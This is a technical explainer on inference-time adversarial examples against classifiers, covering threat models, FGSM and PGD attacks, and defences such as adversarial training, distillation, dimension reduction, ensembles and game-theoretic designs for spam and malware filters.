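# Defending classifiers against adversarial examples at inference time: game theory, adversarial training, defensive distillation, dimension reduction and ensembles

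## Inference-time attacks and the defences that surveys list

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. For example, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign can make a road-sign classifier label it as a speed limit sign, and padding a spam email with innocent words can get it past a filter. Security researchers call this an evasion attack. The attacker alters the inputs to the finished model and leaves the training data alone. Attacks on the training data are called poisoning and need other defences. The stage at which a finished model processes new inputs has several names in the literature, including "inference", "testing" and "deployment".

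Research on defences against evasion goes back to 2004, and surveys often list five families: game-theoretic design, adversarial training, defensive distillation, dimension reduction and ensembles. Many published defences have performed poorly against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

### Logits, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a greyscale image, the input is a row of numbers, one per pixel, which a neural network passes through a series of layers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard form, in which each node multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. In the common "ReLU" design, a hidden node then replaces a negative result with zero. The last layer produces one raw score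 per class, called a logit, and the label is the class with the largest logit.

A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. Here the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

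Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the average loss. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the input pixels, to find which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. Most of the attacks below are based on this calculation.

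Ordinary testing does not reveal a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018) noted in a lecture on defences that machine-learning work has traditionally assumed that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, accuracy on a held-out test set is a good guide to accuracy in use, but the assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs.

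### Spam filters, malware and images

In *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli argue, with some justification, that the subject is older than the 2014 work on image recognition commonly treated as its start. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, had already shown that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email would get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. In 2013 two groups independently had the idea of using the gradient to find such changes. Biggio's group wanted to evade malware detectors. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would flip a label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the alterations they found were almost invisible.

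That year, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on 0.025% of malicious files when the classifier was nonlinear, and they suggested that the nonlinearity protected it. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio's group evaded nonlinear classifiers by following their gradients, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. The low success rate had reflected a poorly suited attack, and versions of this mistake recur throughout the subject.

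### What the attacker wants, may change and knows

A robustness figure therefore needs a threat model beside it, that is, a statement of the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge.

The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In the older security literature, Biggio and Roli call these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks, and use "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular samples or users.

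For the attacker's powers, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Four are in use:

- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every pixel by up to 0.1.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- $L_1$ is the sum of all the changes, and attacks that minimise it tend to alter a few pixels a lot.
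- $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed, whatever the amount.

Pixel values must also stay in their legal range. Some budgets are too large to be meaningful. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker allowed to change each by a little more than 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this argument in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

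Outside images, a norm often describes the attacker's limits poorly. Malware must still work after the attacker edits it, so the attacker may be able to add code but not remove any. Real attackers also don't always use small changes or gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images.

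Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For instance, the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way to test against the worst case. Their definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker needs some knowledge. For example, inserting code that never runs into a malicious program won't hide it from a detector that watches programs run, so the attacker must at least find out which kind of detector they face.

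### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an account of why imperceptible changes can matter, and it needs nothing more than a linear model. Such a model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score $w \cdot x$. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, the score moves by $w \cdot \eta$. With a budget of ε per input, the best choice is to move every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term of the sum is then positive, and the score moves by

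$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each of which is an input to the classifier. If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.1, each pixel contributes only 0.01 on average, but together they shift the score by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. In a two-class model that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a shift from +3.92 to −3.92 takes the model from 98% confidence in one class to 98% confidence in the other.

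Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If every weight has size 0.1 and the signs of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.28 (0.01 times the square root of 784). A model can therefore be stable under random noise and still misclassify an input after a chosen perturbation no larger than the noise. The shift from a chosen perturbation also grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even if the change to each pixel stays the same.

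Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

A deep network is not linear, but one can treat its loss as linear close to a given input. The gradient then takes the place of the weights, and the same recipe gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

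$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss, and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the input. The attack requires one gradient calculation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Goodfellow and colleagues got an error rate of 87.15% with ε = 0.1.

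They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks fail because they are too linear. That inference is weaker than it looks. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its FGSM version lie on the same piece.

In the 2019 measurements, many pieces lay between the two, with more in the FGSM direction than in random directions. Mądry and colleagues likewise found harmful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. The linear arithmetic proves that having many inputs is enough to create adversarial examples, but not that deep networks fail for that reason.

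If the loss bends on the way, it pays to take small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Projected gradient descent, PGD, does this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The set $S$ contains the allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point when a step exceeds the budget. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, starting from a random point inside the budget. An attacker with more time can repeat the run from several starting points and keep the best result. Biggio and Roli point out that iterative attacks of this sort predate the paper (their group had used one in 2013), but this version became a standard benchmark.

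### Attacks without the weights

Both formulas need the gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. If the model returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move along the boundary between the two labels towards the original input. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

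A third method needs few or no queries. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses white-box access to it to make adversarial examples, and sends them to the target. This often works because adversarial examples made against one model tend to fool others too, a property known as transfer.

Transferred examples can also be used to check a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples to harden it. A direct FGSM attack then caused an error rate of 17.9%, while examples made against the original network caused 19.6%. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't, so this result is a warning sign. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), a cleverhans blog post, describes the same pattern for adversarial training and defensive distillation. It attributes the pattern to gradient masking, in which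 the defence flattens the gradient that the attacker relies on but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ widely. Mądry and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network that had 99.2% clean accuracy and 6.4% robust accuracy under FGSM.

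Robust accuracy also varies widely with the attack, even at a fixed budget. The figures below all use an $L_\infty$ budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, against one CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
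| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this network as either 86% or 46% accurate under PGD. To compare defences, Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing attack budget, since the classifier with better clean accuracy may collapse at a smaller budget.

### How surveys sort the defences

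Liu and colleagues' *A survey on security threats and defensive techniques of machine learning* (2018) divides defences into four groups: security assessment, countermeasures in the training phase, countermeasures in the testing or inferring phase, and data security and privacy. According to a summary in Analytics India Magazine, the testing-phase group consists mainly of ways to make the learning algorithm more robust.

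The label "testing phase" refers to when the attack arrives, so the defences listed under it can be applied during training. Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020), who use a similar scheme in *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, state that their defences against testing-phase attacks "are deployed during the training phase that precedes testing". *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* likewise advises that most remedies for attacks at the inference stage have to be in place by the end of training.

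*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by when the defender acts, which puts adversarial training in the training stage. At the inference stage, the defender controls only the input samples and can try to detect adversarial ones, clean them up or add randomness. This arrangement is more useful to anyone building a system, because a team that has bought a finished model and cannot retrain it cannot use adversarial training or distillation. *Beware the Black-Box* instead sorts defences by mechanism, with headings for multiple models, fixed or random transformations of the input, and detection.

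The five families come from several of these lists put together, and they differ in what the defender changes.

In adversarial training, the defender generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Nearly every survey lists it. Of the five defences covered here, only adversarial training is among the three classes that Vassilev and colleagues regard as having held up.

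Defensive distillation also changes the training, by fitting a second network to the softened probabilities that a first network of the same design produces. Oseni and colleagues had already reported that Carlini and Wagner broke this defence, but a February 2026 review, *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, still calls it "a powerful tool". A defence's inclusion in a survey is therefore weak evidence that it works.

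Dimension reduction changes the input so that the attacker has fewer ways to alter it. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019) describes a common version, which uses principal component analysis to compress $n$ features into a much smaller number $k$ and trains the classifier on those. Principal component analysis keeps the combinations of features along which the data vary most. A related defence, "feature squeezing", makes the input coarser, for instance by reducing the number of colours. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019) reports that Grosse and colleagues tried simple feature reduction and found it inadequate.

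In an ensemble, several classifiers process the same input, and a rule such as averaging or voting combines their outputs. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* uses the word in a second sense, for a stack of different defences around one model. Neither kind is safe by default, and Biggio and Roli warn that badly combined classifiers can be easier to evade than a single one.

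Game theory is a way of designing a defence, whereas the other four are types of defence. The designer specifies what the attacker wants and can do, works out the attacker's best reply to each possible classifier, and chooses the classifier that does best given that reply. The result may be a retrained model, a randomised one or a differently weighted ensemble. Adversarial training fits this description, and Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in 2014 that one could see it as learning to play an adversarial game.

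## Modelling the attacker as a player in a game

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Here the players are a defender, whose strategies are the classifiers it could deploy, and an attacker, whose strategies are the ways it could alter its inputs. A payoff function gives what each player gains or loses for every pair of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The game's designer also has to decide who moves first and what each player knows at that point.

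If the players move at the same time, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. If the defender moves first and the attacker sees the result, they are playing a Stackelberg game, and the solution is the classifier that does best against the attacker's best reply. A player with a pure strategy always does the same thing, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities.

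### A worked example with two detectors

Suppose a defender has two malware detectors, and an attacker can tailor a file to evade one or the other. The table gives the probability that each detector catches each kind of file.

| | File aimed at A | File aimed at B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Detector B | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The defender wants to maximise this probability and the attacker wants to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum. If the defender always runs A, the attacker aims at A and the defender catches 20% of files. Always running B catches 30%, because the attacker then aims at B. No pure equilibrium exists, because one side always wants to switch. When the attacker aims at A, the defender prefers B. The attacker then prefers to aim at B, and the defender goes back to A.

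Now suppose the defender runs A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, choosing independently for each file. It catches files aimed at A with probability $0.2p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.5p$, and files aimed at B with probability $0.8p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$. Both probabilities equal 0.5 when $p = 0.4$. Running A 40% of the time therefore guarantees a catch rate of 50%, even if the attacker knows the 40% figure, as long as it can't predict the individual choices. The attacker can limit the catch rate to 50% by aiming at each detector half the time, so no other mix guarantees more.

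The guarantee depends on the table being complete. Suppose the attacker finds a way to build files that each detector catches only 25% of the time. Every mix of A and B then catches 25% of those files, so randomising is no better than always running B. The guarantee also covers only a single attempt, so an attacker who loses nothing by being caught has a 97% chance of getting at least one file through in five tries.

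### Dalvi's spam game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game. The defender has a utility for each outcome, with a heavy penalty for blocking a legitimate email, and loses utility for each feature it measures. The spammer gains a fixed amount of utility for each spam that gets through and loses utility for every change to a message, but can't alter other people's legitimate mail. Both players know all these values.

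The defender starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which treats the words in an email as independent pieces of evidence and adds them up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The filter blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold set by the utilities.

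The spammer moves next and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. Say a message is 3.0 over, and three innocent words would lower its score by 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9. Adding the first two is enough. If each word costs 1 and a delivered spam is worth 20, the change is worth making. In general, finding the cheapest set is as hard as the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores, which made the problem quick to solve.

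The defender then replies to the altered spam. It keeps its estimates for legitimate mail and replaces the probability of seeing message $x'$ as spam with

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

where $A(x)$ is what the spammer would turn $x$ into. The sum covers every original spam that would end up as $x'$. A message just below the old threshold, with a suspicious number of innocent words, now counts as likely spam because that is where a rational spammer's messages land.

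Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The figures below are for the mildest penalty for blocking a legitimate email, which was ten times the penalty for letting a spam email through.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by game-based filter |
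|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam email past the ordinary filter, but the game-based filter prevented nearly all of the damage. The ordinary filter blocked two legitimate emails, while the game-based filter blocked none in the first two attacks and one in the third. Some legitimate emails looked like spam, but a spammer would have disguised such a message, so an undisguised one was probably legitimate.

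These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiments did not test the new filter against a spammer who knew how it worked. The simulated spammer altered its messages to evade the ordinary filter, and the new filter was built to recognise exactly those alterations.

Dalvi and colleagues partly did this in a second experiment, in which the two sides took turns for many rounds. In each round, the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and attacked that model. The game-based filter beat the plain one in every round, but the game never stabilized. Once spammers had padded their messages with certain innocent words, those words no longer indicated legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped the words, which made them indicate legitimate mail again, so the defender's utility alternated between two values.

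An equilibrium would have stopped the cycle, but finding one is hard. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible emails, and a classifier can label each one either way, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible classifiers. Five features give about 4.3 billion. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in a special case, where each change either costs one unit or is impossible, but computing it requires the exact probability of every possible email. They left the general case open. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, are wrong to list this work under zero-sum games and to write that both sides play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

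In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that giving the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier was unrealistic. The objection is fair, but their own work suggests that it matters less than one might think. Dasgupta and Collins report that Lowd and Meek's attacker needed only a few thousand queries to find evasive emails within 17% of the lowest possible cost.

### Both sides move at once

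Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, narrowed the choice of classifiers until they could compute an equilibrium. Their defender chooses the weights $w$ of a linear filter, and all email senders, legitimate or not, form a single opposing player that can shift each training email $x_i$ to a new position $x_i'$. Neither sees the other's choice first. In the version called Nash logistic regression, with every email weighted equally, the two players minimise

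$$\text{defender:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\, w\cdot x_i'}\big) + \frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{sender:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{\,w\cdot x_i'}\big) + \frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_i \lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The defender wants correct labels and small weights. The sender wants low spam scores and small changes, and $\rho_S$ sets how expensive changes are.

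The game is non-zero-sum, which Brückner and colleagues consider more realistic. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, not to maximise the email provider's error rate. A defender that prepares for an opponent who wants to do as much damage as possible may give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody would bother to make.

At least one equilibrium exists if three things hold:

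- Each player's loss function is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth.
- The penalty on each player's own choice is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.
- Each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set.

The equilibrium also needs to be unique, because if there are two and each player aims for a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly. Uniqueness requires further conditions, chiefly that the two loss functions have the same curvature and that the penalties are large enough. For the game above, $\rho_D\,\rho_S \ge 1$ is sufficient. If the sender's penalty for changes is small, the defender must keep its weights small. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave an earlier uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof and the 2012 paper replaced it. In experiments, the algorithms still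 found a single equilibrium when the condition was violated by a factor of four. At factors of eight and sixteen, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria.

Brückner and colleagues first tested the filters against a simulated sender. They scored each filter by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is spam; a perfect score is 1.

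| Emails and filter | Sender changes nothing | Sender plays the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Email provider, ordinary logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Email provider, Nash logistic regression | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists, ordinary logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.958 |
| Mailing lists, Nash logistic regression | 0.984 | 0.976 |

On the provider's mail, the game-based filter scores 0.033 lower than the other filter when the sender does nothing and 0.013 higher when the sender adapts, so it does better on average only if the sender adapts more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14%. A team choosing between the two filters would need a rough estimate of how often its own attackers adapt.

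In a more realistic test, Brückner and colleagues trained filters on old emails and ran them on later ones, in some cases years later. Among the statistically significant comparisons, Nash logistic regression beat ordinary logistic regression in 59 and lost in 5. It had almost no advantage on emails spanning only a few months, where spam had little time to change. The emails came from real spammers, but they weren't reacting to these filters, so the test measured resistance to gradual changes in spam more than resistance to a targeted attack. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and one of the algorithms took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

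The largest practical difficulty was setting $\rho_S$, the sender's penalty for making changes. It strongly affected accuracy on future mail but barely affected accuracy on the recent mail set aside for tuning. Brückner and colleagues concluded that it was hard to estimate without labelled future data or outside knowledge of the sender, and they fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression.

### The attacker sees the filter first

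An attacker who can send test messages and see which ones arrive can adapt to the filter, so a game with simultaneous moves describes this attacker poorly. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn that a defender may be unwise to play a Nash equilibrium if the attacker can probe the filter, if several equilibria exist, or if the attacker doesn't play its part of the equilibrium. In their model, the defender commits to a filter first and the attacker responds with full knowledge of it.

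This means solving one optimisation problem inside another, because each candidate filter has to be judged by the sender's best reply to it. Such problems are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify theirs by assuming that the sender can move an email anywhere in the feature space and that its loss is convex and smooth. The sender's best reply then has a simple form, and standard software can find a good filter, though not necessarily the best one.

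The simplest case shows how the method works. Suppose the sender wants the lowest possible score $w\cdot x'$ and pays $\frac{\rho_S}{2}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$ to change an email. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x' = x - \frac{w}{\rho_S}$$

so every score falls by $\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_S$. The defender can allow for this in advance. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, normally tries to keep both classes at least 1 away from the decision boundary. Here it should keep spam $1+\kappa$ away and legitimate mail only $1-\kappa$ away. The solution of the game is an already known method, the SVM with uneven margins.

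On the same four email collections, the best Stackelberg filter won 69 significant comparisons against an ordinary SVM and lost 6. Against Nash logistic regression it won 16 and lost 14, so the order of moves made little difference on this data. The payoff assumed for the sender mattered more. A Stackelberg filter designed for a sender who wants only to maximise the defender's loss won 2 comparisons against Nash logistic regression and lost 57, which is evidence against assuming a zero-sum game, at least for spam.

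### Why a defender might randomise

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) puts no limit on the shape of the classifier. It considers a finite list of possible attacks, each with a reward $r$ to the attacker. The attacker keeps the reward even if the defender detects the attack, but detection lowers the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount $c_d$ and raises the defender's by the same amount. False alarms lower the defender's payoff. The defender faces an attacker with probability $p$ and an ordinary user otherwise.

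As with the two detectors, most versions of this game have no pure equilibrium, because an attacker who knows the exact rule can stay just outside it, and a defender who knows the exact attack can write a rule to catch it. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by randomizing only among threshold rules of the form "raise the alarm if this behaviour would earn an attacker at least $t$". With 100 possible attacks, this reduces the number of classifiers to consider from about $10^{30}$ to 101.

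The probabilities follow from making the attacker indifferent. If a more rewarding attack carried no extra risk, the attacker would always choose it, so the chance of detection must rise just enough to cancel the extra reward:

$$\pi(r_i) - \pi(r_{i-1}) = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}$$

where $\pi(r)$ is the probability of detection. If rewards go up in steps of 1 and detection costs 120, each threshold in the middle of the range gets a probability of 1/120. The attacker, in turn, copies the behaviour of ordinary users within the most rewarding part of the range, so that the defender can't raise more alarms there without paying for them in false ones.

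Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't describe spam, since a blocked email earns the spammer nothing. It fits a malicious phone app better, because the app may make money for weeks before anyone removes it. The result about thresholds also depends on a fixed penalty for detection, which tax fraud doesn't have, since the fine grows with the amount hidden.

Dritsoula and colleagues also argue that the defender's equilibrium mix is useful even if attackers don't calculate equilibria. It maximises the defender's worst-case payoff, so an attacker who behaves differently can't push the defender below that level. This guarantee holds because the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game. It doesn't hold in the game of Brückner and colleagues, where the defender can do arbitrarily badly if the attacker departs from the equilibrium. Even in Dritsoula's game, a defender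 facing a crude automated script could do better than the equilibrium mix by studying the script.

In *Randomization Matters*, Pinot and colleagues (2020) found a similar need for randomness when perturbations are limited by a budget. They consider a classifier with two classes and an attacker who incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, and prove that no equilibrium exists if both sides are deterministic. If the penalty depends on distance, the best attack moves an input only if it can flip the label, and then only just across the boundary. The altered inputs collect in a thin strip there, so the defender would want to relabel that strip. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions on the data, every deterministic classifier does worse against this attacker than some randomised one.

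In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier and colleagues let both sides randomise. They prove that the best result the defender can guarantee equals the worst the attacker can impose, as with the 50% in the detector example. There are therefore always approximate equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

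These theorems allow a very wide choice of classifiers, but in practice a defender picks at random from a few trained networks. If one perturbation fools all of them, like the file that evades both detectors, the random choice makes no difference. Whether such a perturbation exists is the main thing to check before relying on a randomised ensemble.

### Networks of a fixed size

A team training a neural network usually chooses its layers and their widths, then searches for the best weights. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) point out in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* that the earlier equilibrium results don't cover this case. Those proofs generally assume that each player chooses from a convex set, such as all probability distributions over classifiers, but a mixture of two networks usually isn't another network of the same size.

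Gao and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists, with the network as leader, if each weight lies between fixed limits, the loss is continuous, and the attacker may make any change within the budget. The worst-case average loss then varies continuously with the weights, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set always reaches a minimum. The weights at that minimum are the equilibrium. They are also the exact solution of the min-max problem that adversarial training is meant to solve.

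This doesn't conflict with the results on randomised classifiers. In the detector example, B is the best single detector to commit to and guarantees 30%, so it is a Stackelberg solution among pure strategies. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because once the attacker has aimed at B, the defender would prefer A. The theorem also doesn't establish how robust the best network of a given size is, or whether training will find it. Even that network might fail on most attacked inputs.

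Gao and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the equilibrium network has the highest possible robust accuracy for its size if training uses the margin loss. This loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is negative when the label is right. The claim fails in a small example. Take a one-layer network with a single input $x$, in which the difference between the two logits is $ax+b$ and both $a$ and $b$ must lie between −2 and 2. Let 60% of the data have $x=1$ and belong to the first class, and 40% have $x=0$ and belong to the second. Minimising the average margin loss means maximising

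$$0.6(a+b) - 0.4b = 0.6a + 0.2b$$

and the answer is $a=b=2$. That network puts everything in the first class and is right 60% of the time. With $a=2$ and $b=-1$ it would be right every time, and both figures stay the same if an attacker can move $x$ by 0.1. A very confident success on one group can outweigh a failure on another, so the lowest average loss and the highest accuracy can belong to different networks.

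### When training is treated as a game

In adversarial training, attacker and defender can take turns, each replying to the other's last move. Balcan and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that if each side makes its full best reply every time, they may never reach an equilibrium, even with a linear classifier. Their model does have a unique pure equilibrium, which is robust.

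An example with one weak feature shows why. Suppose the feature averages +0.05 in the first class and −0.05 in the second, and the attacker can move it by up to 0.1. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.05 and +0.05, and retraining makes the weight negative. The attacker then pushes in the other direction, the averages become +0.15 and −0.15, and retraining makes the weight positive again. At the equilibrium, the attacker moves the feature by exactly 0.05, which removes all the information in it, and the classifier ignores it. Dalvi's innocent words cycled in much the same way. Real adversarial training takes small steps and recomputes the attack after each one, so the theorem, which concerns full alternation, does not prove that the usual method fails.

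Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that adversarial training gives the attacker the wrong payoff. The defender wants to minimise errors, but this is hard to do directly because the error count jumps as the weights change. Adversarial training therefore has the defender minimise a smooth loss instead, and has the attacker maximise the same loss. This is reasonable for the defender, since the usual loss, suitably scaled, is never below the error it replaces, but not for the attacker, because a higher loss doesn't always mean an error.

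Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an image that belongs to the first of three classes. With the first perturbation, the network assigns the classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With the second, it assigns 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second makes the network misclassify the image. An attack that maximises the loss chooses the first, so the defender trains the network on an input it already classifies correctly.

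Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one, while the defender still minimises the usual loss. The resulting attack matched and sometimes beat the leading ones. The trained networks were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, but they avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training. The argument differs from that of Brückner and colleagues, who doubt that real attackers want to maximise the defender's loss. Robey and colleagues assume the attacker wants only to cause errors, and change the training procedure to match.

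### Guessing the attacker's payoffs

All of these models need numbers for what the attacker gains and loses by attacking, and a defender rarely has them. One response is to use a Bayesian game, in which the defender lists several types of attacker and gives each a probability. Dasgupta and Collins describe work of this kind. The break-even calculation for the spam filters is a small version of it, with one type of sender who adapts and one who doesn't. These weighted guesses improve on a single guess only if they include the type of attacker the defender actually faces.

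Vorobeychik notes in *Adversarial AI* that Stackelberg security games have been used in practice in homeland security and conservation. In these games, a defender assigns limited protection, such as patrols, to a known set of targets. The evidence for classifiers is more limited. Of the eight groups of studies that Dasgupta and Collins compare, six were tested on spam, one on images and one on stock prices.

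Even so, a rough model can change a decision. Dritsoula and colleagues use theirs to ask whether a network defender should pay for a second sensor. In their example, the sensor helps a lot until the attacker learns about it and adapts, and then much of the benefit disappears. A test on past attacks would show only the benefit before the attacker adapts, and the defender might buy the sensor on that basis.

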